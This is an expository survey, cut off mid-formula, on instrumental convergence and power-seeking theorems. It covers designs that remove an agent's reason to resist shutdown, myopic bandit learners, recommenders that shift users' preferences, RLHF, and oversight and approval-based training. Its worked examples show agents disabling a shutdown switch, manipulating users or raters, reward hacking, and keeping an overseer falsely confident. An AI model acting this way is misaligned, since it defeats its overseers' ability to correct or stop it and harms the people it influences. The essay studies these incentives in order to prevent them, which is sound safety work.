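# Designing an AI Agent's Beliefs and Goals So That Seeking Power Gains It Nothing

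## Why power and survival are useful to an agent, and how that use can be removed

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because those steps help with almost any goal. If the hypothesis holds, an artificial agent could resist its operators even if no one gave it a harmful goal. Operators can confine or monitor the agent to block such steps. They can also choose its beliefs or values so that power and survival gain it nothing, which would remove its reason to take those steps.

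In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The best policy depends on both what the agent expects and what it values. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses about the world before it has evidence, and revises these as it makes observations. A world-model is a hypothesis detailed enough to predict the observation and reward that follow each action. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Designers often build the objective out of rewards, which are numbers the agent receives after acting. They then have to set a horizon, which is how far into the future the agent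 counts reward.

Here, words like "believe" and "want" imply little about a system's psychology. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "has beliefs" for any system that can make predictions about a rich domain and "has goals" for any system that optimises an objective function. An instrumental strategy for such a system is a course of action that is valuable because of what it makes possible later.

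### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He claimed that a goal-seeking system will tend to model its own workings and improve them. As it improves itself, it will tend to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. It will then protect that function from modification and its measure of success from corruption. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. Omohundro thought almost no system would want to change its own utility function, though he allowed for exceptions.

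The standard example is a machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If someone destroyed the machine or changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it has reason to prevent both. It also has reason to acquire matter and energy, because it can use them to make more paperclips. This reasoning holds even if the machine has no fear or ambition and its goal doesn't mention the machine itself.

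### Theorems about resources and options

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the part about resources into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent picks an action for each region, and its pool of resources limits which actions it can pick. Actions may consume resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. They then work out when the agent would leave alone a region whose state doesn't affect its utility. Such a region could represent the place where people live.

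Much depends on whether the region offers what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions there that produces something new and replaces whatever resources it used, as solar panels generate enough energy to make up for their manufacture. If the proceeds would let the agent reach a better result elsewhere than any it could reach without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares mildly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ, the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility.

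Their worked example is a universe of bits in which the agent gets utility for bits set to 1, weighted by region. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, while flipping a bit uses one unit. If the agent gives a region of *m* bits no weight, and at least *m* bits elsewhere start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If the agent gives the region positive weight, it still interferes, burning or setting to 1 essentially every bit there.

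The theorem that an agent must take resources applies only if extra resources allow a better result, so it does not cover an agent that can do as well as possible without them. A weaker theorem still applies to such an agent if it is indifferent to a region and a "cheap lunch" there (a way to extract the region's resources) is compatible with an optimal strategy. In that case, some optimal strategy takes the resources. The agent may therefore either ignore or seize resources that are worth nothing to it, and a design needs a small penalty for taking them, or a tie-breaking rule, to determine which it does.

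Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out limits of the model. It assumes a perfect, more or less omniscient maximiser. It also places the agent outside its environment, so it can represent death only crudely, as a condition after which the agent's actions have no effect.

Shutdown is closer to the centre of the work of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among states that each pay a reward, and in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward further the later it comes, so a γ near 0 means a short horizon. They define the power of a state *s* by averaging over many reward functions *R*. For each one they take the value V* of the best policy from *s*, subtract the reward for being in *s* already, and rescale:

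POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that leads only back to itself has power 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state and remain there has power 2/3, the mean of the higher of two draws, because the agent can choose the better option.

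Their theorem about behaviour compares two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment, parts that no other action reaches. The first part contains a copy of the second if, after relabelling states, every path open in the second matches a path open in the first. When it does, and the rewards in any assignment are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffles as the second, whatever the discount rate. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so almost any region in which the agent keeps running contains a copy of it, and most reward functions therefore favour staying on.

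"At least as often" allows for ties, which depend on the agent's horizon. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. Turner and colleagues observe that, if rewards are identically distributed, the door to a room with many options is then no more likely to be the best choice than the door to a room with few.

The theorem covers optimal policies in environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems seldom meet either condition. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. Its first example is the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: death by a ghost, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a fruit is the best in the other four. The general condition is that changing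 a decision procedure's parameters can retarget it to other outcomes. If every setting that leads to one set of outcomes has *n* reshuffled settings, all distinct, that lead to a second set instead, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as the first. A procedure that picks endings at random satisfies the condition, but one that always walks into the ghost, whatever its parameters, does not.

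### Doubts about what the theorems predict

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts this mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the first claim does not establish the second, because agents have several goals at once. For example, he writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it.

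Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that they only conjecture that it extends to taking resources from others. He also objects that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. To show this, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every other region, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the whole danger, or a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland much as it treats shutdown, in which case counting states does not predict its behaviour.

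Thorstad's remaining objection is his strongest. The count covers shuffled versions of an agent's values, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Some shuffled version of his values swaps those numbers, but it does not follow that he could easily have had those values. A share of reward functions is a probability only if something like a random draw selects the reward function, and training is not a random draw. Thorstad also expects capable systems to learn tolerable values, partly because GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, refused when he asked whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because a model's reply to a question reveals little about how an agent would act over a long task.

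*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more modest version of the thesis on more general assumptions. In its model, an agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. The agent's utility function is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no function, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. The agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another offers and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent is also more likely than not to choose survival, provided that by surviving and doing nothing it could get whatever would have followed its death.

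Real options are seldom nested like this. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one the random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Neither position can be called more powerful in a sense that predicts the choice unless we know which kind of agent is choosing.

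Tarsney adds that the difficulty lessens for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any utility function. The theorems predict much less in a world where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agents have rivals.

The proofs suggest that a goal chosen without regard to the incentive will probably create it, but they do not rule out a designer deliberately choosing a goal or belief that removes it.

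### Ten days and a switch

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on survival itself. In a simple example, an agent earns a reward of 1 a day for 10 days, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will shut it down after day 1. It can spend day 1 disabling the switch, which gives up that day's reward but guarantees the other nine. Its expected reward is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 if it complies and 0 + 9 = 9 if it disables the switch. The whole advantage of disabling the switch comes from the later days. Disabling it gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of shutdown is above one in nine.

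A designer could shorten the agent's horizon. A myopic agent, one that counts only day 1, compares 1 with 0 and complies. Contextual bandits, learners that make one choice and collect one reward per round, are the simplest agents of this kind. A designer could instead change the agent's beliefs. If the agent believes it cannot affect the switch, it expects a 50% chance of shutdown whatever it does, so spending day 1 on the attempt is worth only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A third option is to change the payoffs by crediting the agent with 9 on shutdown, the amount it would otherwise lose. Complying is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 10.

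| Version of the agent | Comply | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all ten days, true beliefs | 5.5 | 9 |
| Counts only day 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Believes nobody can disable the switch | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Receives 9 on shutdown | 10 | 9 |

In each of the last three rows, complying scores exactly 1 more than tampering because tampering loses a day. The designs only reduce the benefit of tampering to zero. If tampering didn't lose a day, the two choices would tie in all three rows. The same gap appears in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's weaker theorem.

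### How a prior and a utility function can do the same work

A false belief and a payment look like very different interventions, but in the arithmetic of expected utility they are close relatives. Let E be an event such as shutdown, and suppose the utility function gives the same total, *c*, to every outcome in which E happens. Writing *a* for an action, *u* for utility and 𝔼 for an average, the expected utility of *a* is

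P(E|a) · c + (1 − P(E|a)) · 𝔼[u | a, not E]

Suppose first that no action can change the probability of E, and that E is not certain. Then P(E|a) is the same for every action, and so are the whole first term and the factor in front of the second. Only 𝔼[u | a, not E] differs between actions, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would if it believed E was impossible.

The effect can change an ordinary decision. Suppose the ten-day agent really cannot touch the switch, and must choose between steady work that yields 1 a day and a project that yields nothing on day 1 and 1.2 on each later day. With ordinary rewards, steady work is slightly better, with an expected total of 5.5 against 0.5 × 10.8 = 5.4 for the project. If the total is instead fixed at 4 whenever the agent is shut down, steady work comes to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and the project to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10.8 = 7.4. The agent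 now chooses the project, as it would if it were certain of running for all ten days, although it still puts the chance of shutdown at 50%. A prior that gives shutdown a probability of zero would have led to the same choice, but its prediction would have been false.

More generally, when an agent's actions cannot affect which hypothesis about the world is true, its choices depend only on the products of probability and utility. A designer can therefore double the weight of a hypothesis, halve every utility under it, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one, without changing any choice.

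Once actions can change the probability of E, the constant gives the agent a reason to change it. Making E more likely replaces some chance of 𝔼[u | a, not E] with an equal chance of *c*, so the agent gains by causing E if *c* is larger and by preventing E if *c* is smaller. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that earns reward for shutting down when people want it to, and so has an incentive to make people want to shut it down. If the reward for shutdown in the ten-day case is raised from 9 to 12, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 + 4.5 + 6 = 11.5, but spending day 1 on provoking a certain shutdown is worth 12. If the reward is cut to 5, leaving the switch alone is worth 8, less than the 9 from disabling it.

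### The research problem of 2016

Taylor and colleagues called the general task "averting instrumental incentives". Earlier researchers had worked on single pressures, such as the incentive to manipulate a shutdown button or to avoid interruption, and had reported major shortcomings in their own designs. Taylor and colleagues proposed looking for a general method that would avert all instrumental pressures, foreseen and unforeseen. Including unforeseen pressures makes the task considerably harder. Compensating an agent for shutdown addresses a pressure that someone has already identified and quantified, but it does nothing about other pressures, such as an incentive to acquire more computing power.

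For an agent whose operators can change its objective, they set out three requirements. The agent should have no incentive to cause or prevent the change, should have an incentive to preserve its ability to update its objective later, and should hold reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the change. They knew of no design that met all three, and the ten-day agent gives some idea why. A payment of 9 meets the first requirement but gives the agent no reason to repair the mechanism if it breaks. The belief that nobody can disable the mechanism fails the third.

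They also did not accept uncertainty about the goal as a substitute. An agent that thinks only its operators know the right objective may treat them with great care, but if it became confident of a wrong objective, the standard incentives to seek power and survival would return immediately.

They also consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's ignorance of a discoverable fact. This condition distinguishes strategies that are actually useless from those an agent only believes are useless. The agent that counts only day 1 would gain nothing by disabling the switch, whatever it discovered about the switch. But the agent that wrongly thinks the switch is out of reach would gain a lot by disabling it. If that agent can learn, one successful experiment changes its comparison from 5.5 against 4.5 to 5.5 against 9.

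The agent can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose operators have to enter the compensation of 9 by hand after the shutdown, and they always do. Disabling the switch then gains the agent nothing, but its choice depends on whether it expects the compensation. If it assigns probability *q* to receiving it, complying has an expected value of 5.5 + 4.5*q*, and the agent will disable the switch unless *q* is at least 7/9, or about 78%.

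## Learners that are rewarded for one choice at a time

When the ten-day agent counted only day 1, it left its switch alone because nothing that happened later had any value to it. Engineers routinely build learners like this, mostly for reasons other than safety. Software that picks headlines for a news site often treats each visit as a separate problem, in which it shows a headline and records whether the visitor clicked. The mathematical model of this setup is called a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Each action is an arm the learner can pull, and the context is the information it has before choosing.

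### Context, action, reward and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lays out the standard protocol, in which the learner plays *T* rounds. In round *t* it observes a context *x*ₜ, such as a visitor's profile, picks an action *a*ₜ from a list, and receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. The reward may be partly random, and μ(*a*|*x*) is its average when the learner takes action *a* in context *x*. The learner never finds out what rewards the other actions would have brought.

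The goal is the largest total reward over all the rounds. Researchers score a learner by its regret, the reward it lost by not knowing μ from the start. *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees* (2017) defines this as a sum over rounds of the gap between the best available average and the average of the action taken:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(a|xₜ) − μ(aₜ|xₜ) ]

One simple algorithm is ε-greedy, where ε is a small probability such as 0.1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version for contextual bandits, which runs as follows:

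1. Use the record of earlier rounds to estimate what each action earns in each context.
2. Observe the present context.
3. With probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest estimate.
4. With probability ε, pick an action at random, each with the same chance.
5. Observe the reward, add it to the record, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a site has two headlines. Among morning visitors, the sports headline has had 20 clicks in 50 showings and the politics headline 3 clicks in 10, so their estimated click rates are 0.40 and 0.30. If the learner picks at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), the next morning visitor sees sports with probability 0.95, since half of the random picks are also sports. If the visitor sees politics and clicks, its estimate rises to 4/11, or about 0.36, which is still below sports. Without the random picks, unlucky early results could stop the learner from ever trying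 politics again.

If ε is well chosen and the estimation method is reliable, this algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bound is 100 over a thousand rounds and 10,000 over a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Other algorithms explore more deliberately and do better. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), simple methods of this kind are so common that in most applications they are not called bandits.

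### The assumption that does the work

The learner tries to maximise its total reward over all *T* rounds, but it acts short-sightedly because the model assumes that earlier actions don't affect the contexts of later rounds. Usually the model draws each context independently from one fixed distribution. If we set aside what the learner finds out, an action then affects only the expected reward for its own round, so the learner can do no better than to pick the best action for the current context.

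Without the assumption, an action has two sources of value:

value of *a* in *x* = μ(a|x) + the best expected total from the next context onwards, given *a*

In a bandit problem, the second part is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest. In the same way, a shutdown that no action could affect made no difference to the ten-day agent's choices. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that, conversely, a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state.

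Only knowledge carries over between rounds. ε-greedy sometimes takes actions with lower estimated rewards so that it can improve its estimates and choose better later. The algorithm has no way to represent any other means of giving up reward now to get more later.

An agent with a discount rate of zero would make the same choices even if it knew that those choices changed later visitors. A learner that maximises the *T*-round total but assumes its choices don't affect later contexts is more like the agent that wrongly believed the switch was out of reach, because its choices could change if it were given a more accurate world-model.

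### An article that changes its reader

Suppose a site shows one reader one article a day for ten days. Article A earns 0.6 each day. Article B earns 0.5 the first day the site shows it, but it changes the reader so that every later day earns 0.9, whatever the site shows. A bandit compares 0.6 with 0.5 and picks A every day, which earns 6.0 in total. A planner that counts all ten days starts with B and earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6.

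The regret formula takes the contexts as given. A was the best choice in every context the bandit faced, so the regret of always showing A is zero. The planner has a regret of 0.1 from day 1. Designers of bandit algorithms try to minimise regret, which does not include the missing 2.6.

The bandit avoids B only because its horizon is very short. A planner that counted just two days would prefer B, by 1.4 to 1.2. If it counted all ten days with discounting, it would prefer B at any discount factor above about 0.25, so making the agent merely impatient would not help.

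A bandit with no incentive to change the reader may still do so by accident. If it uses ε-greedy with ε at 0.1, it shows B with probability 0.05 each day even when its estimates are correct, and the chance that it shows B at least once in ten days is about 40%. Suppose this happens on day 3. On day 4 the site shows A to a changed reader, A earns 0.9, and the learner raises its estimate of A but not of B, even though showing B changed the reader.

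### How the assumption fails

People are poor candidates for fixed contexts, because their tastes can change with what they are shown. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 316 crowdworkers who each read 50 comics and rated each one from 1 to 9. Two of the groups read the same comics, ten from each of five series, in different orders. The 40 people in one group rotated through the series, while the 38 in the other read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If tastes were fixed, each series should have had about the same average rating in both groups, but the averages differed significantly for three of the five series. The largest gap was 0.57 points, for a liberal political comic, and it arose in under 30 minutes.

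People who read comics daily rated every series higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated every series higher in rotation, although these subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each. Boredom could produce this pattern without any lasting change of taste. Either way, earlier recommendations altered later rewards, which breaks the assumption.

Advertising has a similar effect. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) describes earlier work on Google's ad auctions, which modelled how poor ads make people less inclined to click on later ones and good ads make them more inclined. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) develops bandit algorithms designed to deliberately shift the preferences of a population of users. The ten-day planner is also close to commercial practice. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that recommenders were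 traditionally myopic but that companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement.

A myopic learner can still influence people harmfully, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Suppose a third article, C, is clickbait that earns 0.8 today but leaves the reader so disillusioned that every later day earns 0.3. The bandit picks C on day 1, while the ten-day planner avoids it because its total is only 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case with this structure and notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

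Carroll and colleagues set out to reconcile earlier papers that had disagreed about whether short horizons help. They model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can change, and they find that the horizon matters in three ways. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward. In one of their examples, a user dislikes conspiracy content until the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, so the first exposure scores −100 and later ones score +100. Turning him into one therefore gives a positive total for any system that counts three steps or more. But a longer horizon can also make the system count later losses, such as those from clickbait.

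These effects can combine so that influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In another of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16. The paper also proves a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This result supports using short horizons to guard against slow manipulation, though they don't guard against manipulation that works quickly.

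### Choosing among short-sighted learners

The incentive to show B exists whether or not a particular learner responds to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is based on this distinction. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as a change in who visits a site or what they like. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour at more than chance levels given unlimited capacity and training, and *hidden* if the learner would not. In the recommender example, the incentive to show B is present but hidden from the bandit.

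Krueger and colleagues made two small tests to find out what could reveal such an incentive without changing the reward. In the supervised learning test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the square of its error. The most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now but reduces the loss later.

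The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should consider only the current round and defect. The designer wants it to defect, because cooperating would mean giving up reward now to improve its own future.

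Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a method that runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner remained as short-sighted as before, but with large populations the learners often failed. The method ranked learners only by their score on the last step of each interval, but a learner that had cooperated on the step before started the last one in a better position, so the ranking still favored it.

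Failures were more common with larger populations and with shorter intervals, which give the selection process more chances to act. They occurred even when the interval was a single step, and a small example suggests why. If one of five cooperating learners switches to defection, it scores 1/2 and the method copies it. On the next step it scores −1/2, the lowest in the population, and becomes the first candidate for replacement. Replacing population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised the summed reward of the last *T* steps also produced cooperation, but only when *T* was greater than 1.

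A more surprising failure occurred without selection, in Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The researchers set the discount rate to zero and ε to 0.1. Since the agent observes nothing before it acts, this is the ε-greedy bandit described above with the context left blank. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would average each column of the table, giving 0 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation. But an ε-greedy agent usually repeats its last action, so its estimates come mostly from defections after defection, worth −1/2, and cooperations after cooperation, worth 0. The agent always learned to defect unless it was given a contrived start, with one false memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. The runs still show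 that a bandit algorithm can learn to invest in its future when its assumption about contexts is false, even though its objective gives no weight to future reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and the researchers ran the experiment 20 times with selection on accuracy and 20 times without it. With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among learners of equal accuracy, selection went with more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less drift when it was below. The researchers built the influence on users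 into the simulation, so it can't show how strong such effects are on real sites, but it suggests that the problem may grow as learners improve.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive, so it gains no advantage in the comparison. In the two tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and an interval of one step it still occurred up to 20% of the time. It also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling on cooperation. In the recommender simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the drift. The copies had started with identical users but then diverged, so a learner arriving in a new copy faced a different task.

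People can also carry out this kind of selection themselves. If a company trained several myopic recommenders and kept whichever one retained the most users after three months, it would be running a slow version of the same process, because it would be choosing systems by their long-run results even though none had ever been rewarded for them.

### Single responses from a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses the reward model scores highly. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that many RLHF methods simplify this training to a contextual bandit problem, in which the prompt is the context, the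 response is the action, and the score is the reward. These methods treat prompts as independent.

A response is a sequence of tokens, or fragments of words, so one could treat either the whole response or each token as an action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both views and notes that nearly all implementations set the discount rate to 1, since the score applies to the whole response. An opening sentence can therefore earn credit for setting up a good ending. Training doesn't count anything after the response ends, so it gives no credit for making the next prompt easier or the user more dependent.

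Shortening the horizon to one response cannot remove the incentive to influence the rater within the round. People judge a response after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues warn that RLHF may train a model to win them over by any available means, including flattery, a tone of authority, or the omission of inconvenient facts, much as clickbait does. Prompts in the training data are independent of the model's earlier replies, but in a real conversation the user's next message depends on the last reply. A trained model may also have learned goals that reach beyond one response, even if its training rewarded only one response at a time.

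### Agents that take many steps

The bandit description no longer fits the training of agents that use tools, run code or work through a task over many turns. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) models such a task as a sequence of states. Each action moves the environment to a new state, and after *N* turns the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it completed the task. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar model with a reward for each turn and a discount rate. *SAPO* (2026) describes episodes of a fixed maximum length in which feedback is often sparse and an outcome reward arrives only at the end.

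In this setting, training can reward instrumental strategies. Suppose a coding agent can spend its first turn getting administrator access. This completes no part of the task, but if it makes success more likely, training on the final outcome will reinforce it. The agent can also have the same reason to disable its switch as the ten-day agent, with turns in place of days. Yet developers want most preparation of this kind, because an agent that never prepared for later steps could not do long tasks. Some designers instead reward each step only if an overseer approves it on its merits, so the agent gets no reward for effects the overseer did not foresee.

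Episodes can still be independent of each other. *SAPO* draws each task from a fixed distribution, so its training still resembles a bandit problem, with a whole episode in place of a single action. Such training gives no reward for power that outlasts the episode, but it does reward power that is useful within the episode, which includes more kinds of power as tasks get longer.

### A bandit model of human oversight

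Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a person supervising an AI agent. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or stands ready to step in ("oversee"). The game has states that carry over from step to step. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) replaces these states with a fresh context each round, which makes exact results possible. In Tong's game, only the human knows what she values, and only the AI knows whether the action it proposes is sound. The two share one reward, and the human can intervene only if the AI asks.

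In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the operator cannot see. On average, the grasp is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so her expected value for the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would let it go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1270, or about 34%.

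Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator does not treat a question as evidence of danger, the robot expects her to trust it even if it asks, so it topples the stack without asking. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she will respond to a question by stopping the grasp. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot's estimate of the probability that she minds the hazard is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example, that estimate is 50%. The operator's own 30% estimate no longer affects whether the robot should ask. Tong calls the cases where the two arrangements differ a "slab" of avoidable harm.

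Although each round's context is independent of the last, the rounds do not separate as they do in an ordinary bandit, because the two players' shared beliefs carry over. If the robot goes ahead with the bad shelf, there is a 90% chance of a dropped item or a toppled stack. Neither can happen with a sound shelf, so either one shows the operator that the shelf is bad. Teaching her this way has an expected loss of 840. The robot can also teach her by asking a question. Tong considers a case where the same situation repeats and the operator responds to a question only from the next round. The robot then asks, at a loss of 100, in a round when she will trust it regardless, and in later rounds she stops the grasp.

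This policy does better than never asking if the probability that she minds the hazard is greater than the one-round threshold (12%) divided by the discount rate. If that probability is 50%, the discount rate has to be above about 0.24. A robot that counted only the current round would never send the warning, so the short horizon that removes the motive to manipulate people also removes a motive to inform them.

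Tong's results are theoretical, and the best policy over many rounds is still unknown, as is what happens when physical states also persist. But the model shows that independent contexts alone do not remove a far-sighted agent's reason to influence later rounds. The agent must also be unable to influence anything else that lasts from one round to the next, including what people believe about it. In this model the robot and the operator share a reward, so the robot's incentive to influence her beliefs works to her benefit. A far-sighted robot rewarded only for speed would also have an incentive to influence those beliefs, and could gain by keeping her confident that the shelf was safe.

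## Long tasks without long-term reward

A learner that counts only the reward of its current step gains nothing by preparing for later steps. Suppose an agent first writes tests that describe what a program should do, then writes the program. If only the finished program earns reward, training the agent one step at a time gives it no reason to write good tests. The agent will miss any plan whose early steps are useful only because of the reward that later steps earn.

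One remedy keeps the agent's horizon short and relies on an overseer for foresight. The overseer, which may be a person, a team or another model, scores each step by how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent maximises only that score. The agent can learn to write thorough tests because the overseer predicts they will help, without receiving credit for their later results.

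### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described such an agent in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the wiki Arbital. His agent, Arthur, has an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to give an actual rating. Arthur can therefore base every decision on how Hugh would rate the options after hours of thought, with help from assistants and computers. This applies even to very small choices, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next.

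Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by the less capable of the two. Christiano accepted this limit, partly because he expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal would have reason to hide the problem from him.

Arthur's choices still depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gave −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating would be 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and Arthur would stay off it.

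In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped this design with others that serve "the short-term instrumental preferences of their users". Hugh's ratings are judgements about means, and they are Arthur's whole objective.

### From approval to a training method

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want if they understood it.

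In state *s*ₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a*ₜ that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + 𝔼[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

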